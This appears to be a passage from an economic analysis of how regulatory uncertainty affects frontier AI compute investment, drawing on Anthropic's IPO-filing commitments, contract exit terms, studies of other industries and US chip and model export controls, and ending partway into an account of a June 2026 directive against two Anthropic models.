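To commit early, a developer has to be confident that the exemption will hold. The November chip rule gives the existing data centres it affects only 90 days' grace, so buying chips early protects them very little. The Bureau of Industry and Security's position on past rentals makes early buying even less attractive. A builder in Texas has a better reason to hurry, since it may be able to get a permit before January's promised pause.

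In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Hassett and Metcalf (1999) compare two kinds of uncertainty about an investment tax credit. If the credit changes continually, like a share price, more uncertainty delays investment. If it jumps between a high and a low level, more uncertainty can bring investment forward, because firms hurry to claim the high credit while it lasts.

Suppose a data centre costs 10 and is worth 10, and a state pays a rebate of 2 to anyone who builds. If there is a 30% chance that the state will abolish the rebate within a year, building now gains 2, while waiting a year gains 0.7 × 2 ÷ 1.1 = 1.27 at a 10% discount rate. If the state has no rebate but has a 30% chance of introducing one, building now gains nothing and waiting gains 0.55. The prospect of an abrupt policy change therefore encourages early investment only when current terms are good and the investor can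 lock them in.

A rebate is easier to lock in than permission to sell a frontier model, because the state pays the rebate once. The June directive applied to two models that Anthropic had already released, and Anthropic could not have protected them by signing its compute contracts earlier.

### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 showed how far ahead a frontier developer commits. To sell shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The latest figures are in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute.

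Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030, which leaves about $381 billion after September 2027, or roughly $117 billion a year. Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. The company can't meet these obligations from its present revenue, so it is relying on several more years of growth under rules that don't exist yet.

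The share that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the compute is less certain. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) put it at about 80%, but of a smaller total from a confidential draft. That matches the share of the draft's total owed to four suppliers: $161.2 billion to Broadcom, $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. By November, the same four accounted for about $437 billion, just under half of the $900.9 billion total. The share Anthropic must pay regardless is probably higher than that, because some smaller suppliers' contracts are also hard to leave.

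News reports gave different totals for Anthropic's commitments, largely because they counted different things. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays a Fortune report, counts capacity Anthropic had reserved for 2028 to 2031. Tom's Hardware counts every deal named in the October filing, including contracts with a maximum but no minimum. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that the company's own total was $895.4 billion on 2 November, but its table of contractual obligations showed only about $320 billion.

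| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About $320 billion | Obligations table in the 2 November amendment, mostly purchase commitments | National Law Review |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases; up to $750 billion with chip leases | Kahn |
| At least $518 billion | Six partners in the confidential draft, including more than $20 billion for AMD chips | Reuters |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements plus $125–150 billion of reserved capacity | UA.News |
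| $782–807 billion | All deals named in the October filing, including maximums and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the 2 November amendment | National Law Review |
| $900.9 billion | The same measure on 10 November | EconoTimes |

The largest total, $895.4 billion, excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed dollar amounts, National Law Review notes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) says these payments would cover further Google chips and the AMD agreement. But the total included contracts signed after 30 September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), so dividing it by the company's cash at that date mixes two periods.

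Two press totals can also match by coincidence. Kahn reaches $750 billion by adding chip leases to cloud contracts. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reaches the same figure by combining more than $600 billion of existing deals with as much as $150 billion of deals still under negotiation.

### Who pays if a rule goes wrong

Most of Anthropic's large contracts are take-or-pay, so it owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than its minimum with Google, for example, it has to pay Google the difference. The terms for ending these contracts vary a good deal.

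| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (leases on Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Only on default |
| Google | About $121 billion | If Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | If Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
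| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | After a similar breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | After missed delivery or availability targets, or a similar breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure its building in time; otherwise after a similar breach or missed delivery |

*Terms from Tom's Hardware; Google's amount from Hindustan Times. SpaceXAI is the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds.*

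Under these terms, who bears the regulatory risk depends on what a rule does. If a moratorium stops Lambda from securing its building, Anthropic can get out of most of that contract. Nscale bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, so Nscale bears much of the risk of a late permit or a blocked chip shipment. But if a new rule stops Anthropic from selling a model, Google, Amazon and Broadcom can still deliver everything they promised, and Anthropic still has to pay.

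A change-in-law clause can alter this division. If a new law makes the contract illegal or more expensive to perform, the clause might let the supplier raise its price, let either side suspend the contract, or require them to renegotiate. Mondaq describes an EU proposal from January 2026 that could make data-centre operators remove components they have already installed if the European Commission considers the supplier high-risk. An operator with a fixed-price contract would have to pay for the replacements itself, unless a change-in-law clause let it charge the tenant. Tom's Hardware's summary of Anthropic's exit rights mentions breaches, defaults and missed deliveries but not changes in law, though the full contracts may contain such clauses.

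A developer usually has to pay for the right to leave a contract early. Suppose a supplier spends 10 on the data centre in the two-regime example and rents it to the developer at cost. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer gains 6 under the lenient regime or loses 4 under the strict one, as if it owned the building. If the developer can instead leave for a fee of 1.5, the supplier loses 2.5 under the strict regime, because it is left with the fee and a building worth 6. To break even on average, the supplier has to charge the developer 2.5 more under the lenient regime. The developer then gains 3.5 or loses 1.5, so its average gain is still 1.

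The exit right creates real savings only if the supplier can find a better use for the capacity. If another customer would pay 9 for it under the strict regime, an exit fee of 1 covers the supplier's loss. The developer then gains 6 under the lenient regime or loses 1 under the strict one, for an average of 2.5. Signing immediately is better than waiting even if a year's delay destroys just over 3% of the capacity's value under the lenient regime.

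Anthropic's contracts roughly fit this pattern. Tom's Hardware notes that the contracts for Nvidia capacity, apart from Microsoft's, are the easiest for Anthropic to leave. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA, cited in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), says Google's chips suit a narrower range of users and are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's. A supplier that can easily find another customer has less reason to insist on a contract that the first one can't leave.

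Either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can end their compute agreement. SpaceX also uses its computers for its own AI models, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic can leave if strict rules reduce its need for compute, but SpaceXAI can take the capacity back if lenient rules make it more valuable.

If Anthropic couldn't pay, other companies would bear some of the loss. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's sale price. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. A strict national rule could both cause the default and lower the sale price, since other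 developers would also want fewer chips.

Anthropic is also taking on some risks that hyperscalers used to carry. Reuters describes a shift from cloud services towards dedicated data centres and directly leased chips. In February, the company promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its own data centres. In June, US regulators were still asking grid operators to explain or reform their rules for such connections, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The promise settles part of what Anthropic will pay before regulators decide, and may make a state less likely to impose harsher terms later. It doesn't yet cover capacity that Anthropic leases in existing data centres.

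### Why spending reacts slowly to news

Once a developer has signed a take-or-pay contract, bad news about regulation can't reduce what it owes. When Anthropic switched off two models for 18 days in June, its minimum payments to Google and Amazon would not have changed. Even the SpaceXAI contract requires 90 days' notice to end. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, so Anthropic would owe about $9.3 billion more over the notice period.

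Spending in 2027 will mostly reflect contracts from 2025 and 2026. A researcher who compared it with the regulatory news of 2027 could wrongly conclude that developers don't care about regulation. New contracts and short-term rentals should respond sooner. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Its total compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter was about $9.9 billion, so if that total includes all the short-term compute, about half of the spending was fairly flexible. The fixed share will rise as payments on the larger contracts begin.

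Anthropic kept signing new contracts after the June directive. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments, including leases, between the end of June and late October. The government had lifted the directive by then, and some of these deals were probably already under negotiation. But a company that expected such directives to become routine would have had a strong reason to hold back.

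### Could demand explain all of it?

A simpler explanation for these purchases is that customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. Its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, because sales grew much faster than the capacity Anthropic had ordered earlier. When it ran short, it paid considerably more for short-term compute than it pays under its long-term contracts.

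Amodei explains the purchases in the same way. According to EconoTimes, he told a conference in December 2025 that buying too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This is a cautious response to uncertainty about demand, and it affects how much Anthropic buys more than when. It may also help explain why the company then ran short of capacity.

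Demand is a good explanation for the rush to secure capacity for 2026 and 2027, but a less complete one for obligations that run to 2045, since nobody can forecast AI sales that far ahead. Suppliers and their lenders may require long contracts before they will pay for buildings and power plants, which would explain the length of these obligations even if regulation played no role.

Pre-emption is hard to separate from demand as a reason to buy compute early. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), that it competes for compute with richer companies. Strong demand makes it costly to let them have the capacity. A company with no rivals might still have bought early to serve its customers, but it could have made some of them wait for cheaper chips.

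There is much less evidence that Anthropic bought ahead of particular rules. If it had, its contracts should cluster before regulatory deadlines and cover the places or equipment that the rules would restrict. The Google and Amazon commitments began in April and May, and the SpaceXAI deals followed between May and October, but no obvious deadline explains their timing. US chip controls restrict exports, so they give a company little reason to hurry to rent capacity inside the United States.

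Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI is consistent with a preference for flexibility, because Anthropic could leave it more easily than its other contracts. The deal was worth nearly $45 billion in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and up to $120.5 billion by October. Uncertainty about future rules would make such a contract attractive, but so would uncertainty about future sales. SpaceXAI may also have had chips available when Anthropic needed them.

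Regulatory uncertainty may affect investment even when demand is strong. If a year's delay would eliminate 40% of a data centre's value under the lenient regime, the developer in the two-regime example builds now, despite a 50% chance of the strict regime. But it might have built a larger data centre, or accepted a contract with no exit, if Congress had already chosen the lenient regime.

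## What studies of other industries found

Nobody can observe how much compute Anthropic would have bought under settled rules. Economists have come closer to estimating the effect of regulatory uncertainty in other industries, where they could study thousands of firms or a policy change that affected some firms much more than others.

### Newspapers and elections

The best-known estimate for American companies comes from Gulen and Ion (2016), who compared firms' capital spending with an index of policy uncertainty based mainly on newspaper coverage in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*. The figures below come from Szudejko (2016), *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*. The sample covers 10,278 firms, with quarterly data from 1987 to 2013. When the index doubles, the average investment rate falls by about 8.7%, so a firm that would have invested $100 million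 in a quarter invests about $91 million. The effect can last for eight quarters.

Gulen says in Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017) that the fall in investment deepens over the first four or five quarters. Firms catch up once the uncertainty is resolved, but the rebound takes two to three years. Because investment recovers, firms seem to be delaying it more than cancelling it.

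The main weakness is that all firms face the same index in any quarter, and the index rises in bad times, when firms would cut spending anyway. It nearly tripled during the 2008–09 financial crisis. Gulen and Ion attribute about a third of that period's 32% fall in investment to policy uncertainty, but this is probably their least reliable number because so much else was going wrong. They control for general economic uncertainty, and Karolyi, in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, notes that the index holds up well against many such controls. The effect is also stronger for firms whose investments are hard to reverse, as the theory of waiting predicts.

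The index covers taxes and public spending as well as regulation, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of regulation. Bonaime, Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?*, found that uncertainty about regulation had among the strongest effects on mergers, alongside uncertainty about taxes, government spending, and monetary and fiscal policy. The effect was again larger for deals that were harder to reverse.

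Elections offer a cleaner test because most aren't timed in response to the economy. In *Political uncertainty and corporate investment cycles*, Julio and Yook (2012) found that firms invest 4.8% less in election years on average, after controlling for growth opportunities and economic conditions. Their sample covers listed firms in 48 countries from 1980 to 2005, according to the Cato Institute (2011). In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that firms' cash holdings rose by 5.4% in the year before an election, which suggests firms were keeping the money ready. Investment fell more around close elections and in politically sensitive industries.

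Some governments can choose when to call an election, which weakens this design a little, but American states set the dates for electing governors by law. In *Political Uncertainty and Investment*, Jens found that investment falls 5% before these elections, and up to 15% among firms that are particularly exposed to politics. Close races tend to happen in downturns, so Jens isolated the effect of closeness by using term limits, which can make a race closer by removing the incumbent. A simpler method understated that effect by more than half. The rebound in investment after an election depended on whether voters re-elected the incumbent.

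Elections also help to separate the effects of uncertainty from those of expected regulatory burden. Some winners tighten the rules and others relax them, so over hundreds of elections the changes in burden should roughly cancel out. However, elections create uncertainty about nearly everything a government does, not just regulation.

### A tariff that never came

During the 1990s the United States charged low tariffs on Chinese goods, which Congress could withdraw each year. In 2000 the average tariff was 4%, and it would have jumped to 31% if Congress had withdrawn the low rates. Congress never did, and the threat ended when China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The tariffs Chinese exporters paid hardly changed.

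Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, used this episode to measure the effect of the threat alone. Among thousands of products, those facing the largest potential tariff increases had the fastest export growth between 2000 and 2005. The pattern appeared only in industries where firms must spend money they can't recover to start exporting, and it held after they controlled for changes in American demand and Chinese supply. Using a model to add up the effects, they estimate that ending the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by about 38%, roughly a third of the growth in that period.

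Handley and Limão's estimate is especially useful because it separates the effect of a lower expected tariff from the effect of less uncertainty. If exporters had seen a 10% chance of the high tariff, for example, the expected tariff would have been 6.7%. A treaty fixing the tariff at 6.7% would have removed the uncertainty without changing the expected tariff, while a treaty fixing it at 4% would have reduced both. Handley and Limão estimate the actual probabilities from the data and find that a large fraction of the effect came from narrowing the range of possible tariffs. The rest came from locking in a tariff below the expected one.

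The result depends on their model and on how quickly trade responds to policy. In *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, Alessandria, Choi and Ruhl cite research in which the long-run response to freer trade is more than three times the short-run response. China first obtained the low tariffs in 1980, and the products with the most to lose from a return to high tariffs had also gained the most from that cut. Some of their growth after 2001 may therefore have been a delayed response to the 1980 cut.

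The same threat also led firms to stockpile. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019) argue in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* that stockpiling explains why trade may hold up before a feared tariff increase and then fall sharply even if the increase never comes. A researcher who looked only at the months before a vote could conclude that the threat did no harm. Chip purchases ahead of an export rule could mislead researchers in the same way.

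### Power companies and changing rules

A power plant resembles a data centre more closely than most investments do because it is expensive, lasts for decades and can't move. In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Fabrizio (2013) studied what happened after American states began requiring utilities to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources. Similar laws had very different results. New York added an average of 222 megawatts a year and Connecticut only 4, according to slides for an earlier version of the paper, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011).

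States also differ in size and wind, so Fabrizio looked at how reliable each state's policies had been. The renewable requirements brought less new investment in states that had earlier passed and then repealed electricity market reforms. A state's record is a sensible measure of uncertainty, since investors can see it before they build. But investors in a state with a history of repeals might also expect lower average income, because they think the state is more likely to withdraw its support. The result therefore combines the effect of uncertainty with the effect of a less favourable expected policy.

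Holburn (2012) compares Texas with Ontario. By 2010 Texas had far surpassed its renewable energy target for 2015, while Ontario had built barely half of what it had planned for 2010. Holburn argues that higher regulatory risk in Ontario was one cause, though a comparison of two places can't rule out many other explanations.

By contrast, *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009), a case study covering 80% of German power generation, found that companies did not necessarily postpone investments despite uncertainty about the European Union's emissions trading scheme. The scheme requires power stations to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In its early years, nobody knew how many permits later rounds would provide. Governments resolved that uncertainty all at once when they settled each round, which gave companies good reason to wait before investing.

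The study gives three motives for investing despite regulatory uncertainty. Companies wanted to secure resources before competitors did, which for a power company might mean a good site or a place in a turbine maker's order book. They could also combine a new plant with assets they already had, such as land, staff and grid connections, which made the plant worth more to them than to a newcomer. Finally, they wanted to relieve pressure from politicians and the public, who might have seen a refusal to invest as a sign that the companies were failing to do their job.

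Developers lose more by waiting when they compete for sites, as in the earlier two-developer example. Existing assets make a project profitable under a wider range of rules. Public pressure makes delay politically damaging, an effect that an ordinary profit calculation would leave out.

A case study can explain why companies invested, but it can't measure how much more they would have invested under settled rules. Managers may give flattering reasons for their decisions. Germany also gave new power stations free permits in those years, which encouraged companies to build regardless of what they expected in the future.

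### First entrants in medical devices

The first company to bring a new type of medical device to market has to apply for approval before anyone knows exactly what the application should contain. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that these pioneers spend 7.2 months (34%) longer in the American approval process than the companies that follow them.

Stern found little sign that the delay arose because regulators needed more time to understand unfamiliar technology, since approval times were largely unrelated to how new the technology was. Published guidelines made much more difference. For nine types of device, approvals were about 40%, or 6.1 months, faster after the regulator issued guidelines, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*.

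The guidelines specified what companies should submit without moving their devices into a less demanding approval process, so this is fairly good evidence on the effect of uncertainty about what a rule requires. But regulators may write guidelines once they have become comfortable with a type of device, and would have worked faster anyway. Stern also measures time in the approval process, which alone can't show how many devices companies decided not to develop. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they find the delay harder to finance.

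A pioneer pays to find out what the regulator wants, and its competitors can then use what it learned, so each company has a reason to let another go first.

### When a new law brings both cost and doubt

The effects of a rule's cost can be hard to separate from those of uncertainty about its meaning, as with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Lawmakers enacted the GDPR in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture-capital deals in Europe and the United States between 2014 and 2019. After the law took effect, the monthly number of European deals fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. Jia and colleagues suggest that both compliance costs and uncertainty were responsible.

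*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* reports considerably smaller effects on deals between 2016 and 2018, when the law's text was final but had not yet been enforced, than after the law took effect. A start-up that raised money in 2017 would soon have to comply, so deals should already have fallen sharply if doubt about the law's meaning was enough to deter investors. This seems to favour cost, rather than uncertainty, as the explanation. But investors may not have worried much about the law's meaning until regulators could impose fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue.

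The effect was largest in the first six months and partly persisted into 2019. Why it weakened is also unclear. Investors may have relaxed as they learned how regulators would behave, or start-ups may have finished the one-off work of complying.

Investors from farther away reacted more. Relative to American start-ups, European ones lost 22.2% of their deals with investors from outside the EU, 15.8% of those with investors from other EU countries, and 12.1% of those with domestic investors. Local investors were probably less uncertain about how their national regulator would enforce the law. But foreign investors may also have faced higher costs to check whether a start-up complied, and they had more attractive places to put their money. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) later found that American investors also became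 less likely to lead European deals or to invest alone.

In a separate paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the law's enactment in 2016 had already affected investors who were putting money into industries outside their usual ones. This is the best hint that uncertainty mattered by itself, because these investors probably knew least about what the law would mean for a particular start-up, and the start-ups had no new duties yet. However, the investors could already foresee the costs.

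The 26.1% figure may also overstate Europe's loss. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals, and ten European deals move to the United States because of the law. Europe loses 10% of its deals, but the ratio of European to American deals falls from 1 to 0.82, an apparent loss of 18%.

### Does uncertainty matter more than regulation?

In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) apply this kind of evidence to AI. They are responding to President Trump's executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws, and they think the order itself may create uncertainty. They claim that regulatory uncertainty is "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself". To support that claim, studies would need to measure the two effects separately, ideally in the same industry.

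Few of the studies that Vinals Musquera and Brennen describe isolate the effect of regulatory uncertainty. The research on medical devices comes closest, but it mostly measures time. A paper covering 61 countries found that profits fell by 8% at firms heavily exposed to European markets after GDPR took effect. That figure combines the effects of the law's costs and any uncertainty about it. Vinals Musquera and Brennen acknowledge that another GDPR finding, a shift from radical to incremental innovation, may partly reflect uncertainty about how to comply. They also cite a study of uncertainty about monetary policy, which affects how easily firms can borrow but isn't regulation.

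Handley and Limão separate the effect of tariff levels from the effect of uncertainty about them, and find that uncertainty accounts for a large part of the total. But Rogers found in *Regulating the Innovators* that deregulating medical devices increased the quantity and quality of new technologies, especially among smaller and less experienced firms. So the strictness of a rule can matter a great deal too, although lighter review probably also reduced uncertainty about whether a device would be approved.

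It's also unclear what "more disruptive" would mean, since there is no natural way to compare an amount of uncertainty with an amount of regulation. In the earlier two-regime example, settling on either regime removes all the uncertainty, but the developer builds only under the lenient one.

The evidence better supports Vinals Musquera and Brennen's claims that uncertainty delays investment and that clear guidance and predictable enforcement would help. It doesn't show that a clear, strict AI law would do less harm to investment than an uncertain, mild one.

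### How far the findings apply to frontier AI

Frontier developers differ from the firms in these studies in ways that affect how much they lose by waiting and how easily they can back out of an investment. The comparison below is rough because companies within each group vary widely.

| Firms studied | Can they undo the investment? | How many firms? | Cost of a year's delay | Access to capital |
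| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | Chips partly; sites and fixed contracts hardly at all | A handful | High: lost customers and ageing chips | Very large, but some rely on continued growth |
| Listed companies (Gulen and Ion; Julio and Yook) | Varies | Thousands | Usually moderate | Mostly good |
| Chinese exporters (Handley and Limão) | The cost of entering the market is lost | Thousands | Moderate | Often limited |
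| German power companies (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Hardly at all | A few large ones | Fairly low, because demand grows slowly | Good |
| Device makers (Stern) | Spending on development and trials is lost | Many, some small | High for a new product | Hard for small firms |
| European start-ups (Jia and colleagues) | Investors can refuse the next round | Thousands | High for the start-up, low for the investor | Depends on new investors |

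Uncertainty affects investments more when they are hard to reverse. Studies of capital spending, mergers and exports have found this using different methods, and it is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Doubt about future rules should therefore affect spending on new sites more than spending on chips that a company can resell or move.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to frontier AI developers. If the 8.7% estimate applied to the roughly $117 billion a year in costs that Anthropic expects to incur between late 2027 and 2030, a doubling of policy uncertainty would cut its spending by about $10 billion a year. But Anthropic has already signed contracts for that spending, so uncertainty could reduce only new contracts. An AI developer also loses more by waiting a year than the average company does. For both reasons, the estimates from American companies and elections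 probably overstate the fall in frontier developers' near-term compute spending.

These averages may understate the effect on a new data centre in a state that is threatening a moratorium, because they include many firms that had little at stake in any particular policy. Jens found effects up to three times as large among exposed firms. A developer choosing a site in Texas is very exposed to the next governor's decisions on permits, and it can often build in another state instead.

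The German power companies are probably the closest match to frontier AI developers. They were large, few and competing for scarce sites, and they invested in long-lived plants under rules that could change abruptly. Frontier developers have even more to lose by waiting, because demand for AI is growing far faster than German electricity demand ever did. But they may face pressure both to build and not to build, because national politicians want new data centres and many local residents oppose them.

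The GDPR estimate would badly overstate the effect on Google, which can pay for much of its investment out of profits. It is more relevant to a neocloud or a new AI company that needs outside money every year or two, since investors can decline to fund its next round.

Stern's findings apply best to new duties such as audits and incident reports, where the first developer to comply may have to work out what regulators want. They apply less well to model releases, because American developers generally don't need approval to release one. Early guidance on audits would give developers less reason to wait for a competitor to go first.

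All these studies also averaged over many firms or products. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one large contract could hide a 5% fall in everyone else's investment.

Uncertainty may also mostly harm companies that have not yet become frontier developers. In Handley and Limão's model, the threat of high tariffs mainly keeps new exporters out and stops existing ones from upgrading, while firms that have already paid to enter the market can keep selling there. If AI works similarly, doubt about future rules might barely change spending by today's leading developers but still reduce the number of companies that try to compete with them.

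## How sudden changes to US chip and model controls affected investment

Most of the companies in those studies had little to do with AI, but the US government's abrupt changes to its controls on AI chips and models since January 2025 provide some direct evidence. Each change had a direct cost, such as lost sales, and also altered what companies expected the government to do next. Only the second effect comes from uncertainty, and the two usually occurred together.

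### A chip rule that never applied

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, its worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, a week before it left office in January 2025. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written before that date, describes the scheme's three tiers. Eighteen countries could buy advanced chips freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced an effective ban. The remaining countries, which formed the middle tier, could buy chips subject to caps and security conditions. American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could place no more than 25% in the middle tier, with no more than 7% in any one of those countries.

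The caps depended on a company's total computing capacity worldwide, so a company that wanted 1 gigawatt of AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates would have needed about 14 gigawatts worldwide, assuming it used the same chips throughout. Supporters of the rule expected it to change little at first, since well over half of the world's AI compute was already in the United States. The rule would have mainly constrained countries that planned to expand their data centres quickly, and Rhodium Group thought the Emirates and Saudi Arabia were the main targets.

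Rhodium Group also thought the Trump administration might simplify the rule and bargain with countries one by one. It expected this to favour the Emirates and cause trouble for European countries in trade disputes with Washington. A company planning a site in Abu Dhabi therefore had good reason to wait, because its terms would probably improve and it might know by mid-May. A company considering Poland or Austria, which were also in the middle tier, could be less confident that waiting would help.

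On 13 May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. That same day Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company, announced it would buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. Nine days later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi.

The timing of these Gulf deals suggests, at most, that the rule delayed their signing by a few months. Deals of this size take months to negotiate, so the companies were probably planning them while the rule was still pending. President Trump was also visiting the Gulf that week, which gave everyone a reason to announce then. The buyers still needed chip licences under older rules, and the Commerce Department didn't authorise Humain and G42, the Emirati company building Stargate UAE, to buy up to 35,000 chips each until November 2025. The rule's caps never applied, so any effect on the deals came from anticipation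 of the caps.

This period is harder to interpret because, a week after the rule appeared, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that led investors to question how much compute AI would need. US cloud companies still planned very large investments, and Rhodium Group considered the next two to three years of American spending on large data centres mostly settled. A rule about foreign sites could move new projects between countries much more easily than it could change total investment.

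Companies can also respond by changing who owns them. By September 2026, G42 was considering US ownership to protect its access to chips, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Capital expenditure data alone would not show this response, although it could determine whether G42 can fill its data centres.

### Nvidia's H20 and the Chinese market

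Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 US limits on chips sold to China. Buyers elsewhere could get better chips, so the H20's value depended on those limits staying the same. Rhodium Group thought in early 2025 that a ban on such chips was likely. On 9 April, NPR reported that the administration had dropped a plan to restrict the H20. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip in China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely.

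Nvidia warned investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. In the quarter ending 27 April, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It forecast revenue of $45 billion for the following quarter, and said this would have been about $8 billion higher without the restriction.

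If Nvidia had known a year earlier that sales would stop in April, it would still have lost the $8 billion of revenue, but it would have made fewer H20s and avoided much of the $4.5 billion charge. The charge is therefore closer to the cost of being surprised, since the lost revenue came from the restriction itself.

Making the chips wasn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose an H20 costs 5 to make, sells for 10 in China, and is worth only 1 if the government closes that market. Making it is profitable on average if the chance of being allowed to sell it there is above 44%. Chips take months to produce, so Nvidia had to decide whether to make them well before it knew whether it could sell them in China.

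Chinese buyers had a reason to order H20 chips early, and press reports in April 2025 put their orders for the first three months of the year at $16 billion or more. This looks like stockpiling, and there was a recent precedent. The media reported planned US controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, six months before the controls were introduced in December 2024. Rhodium Group notes that this gave Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, ample time to build up a stock. But DeepSeek's success had also raised Chinese demand for chips that could run its models, and the order totals don't show how much of the buying came from that demand rather than fear of a ban.

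The policy then changed several more times. In July 2025 the US government assured Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to October, but left them out of its official forecast. It sold about $50 million worth. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share, and BIS set out licensing terms in January 2026.

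Nvidia excluded several billion dollars of possible sales from its forecast, which is a fairly direct sign of uncertainty, although by then Chinese policy mattered at least as much as American policy. Nvidia's total revenue kept growing because of demand from the rest of the world, so it was hard to tell from the total alone that the company had lost most of a large market.

Chinese developers don't seem to have stopped investing. In September 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek was planning a major order of Huawei chips for a new data centre, and that ByteDance had secured a $30 billion loan as its AI investments grew. Component shortages could delay the Huawei chips. These reports fit a change of supplier better than a fall in investment, but the Chinese government was also pressing companies to buy domestic chips, so US controls can't fully explain the change.

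### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Developers had little warning that the government might stop a model release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later.

Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply (News Times, 2026).

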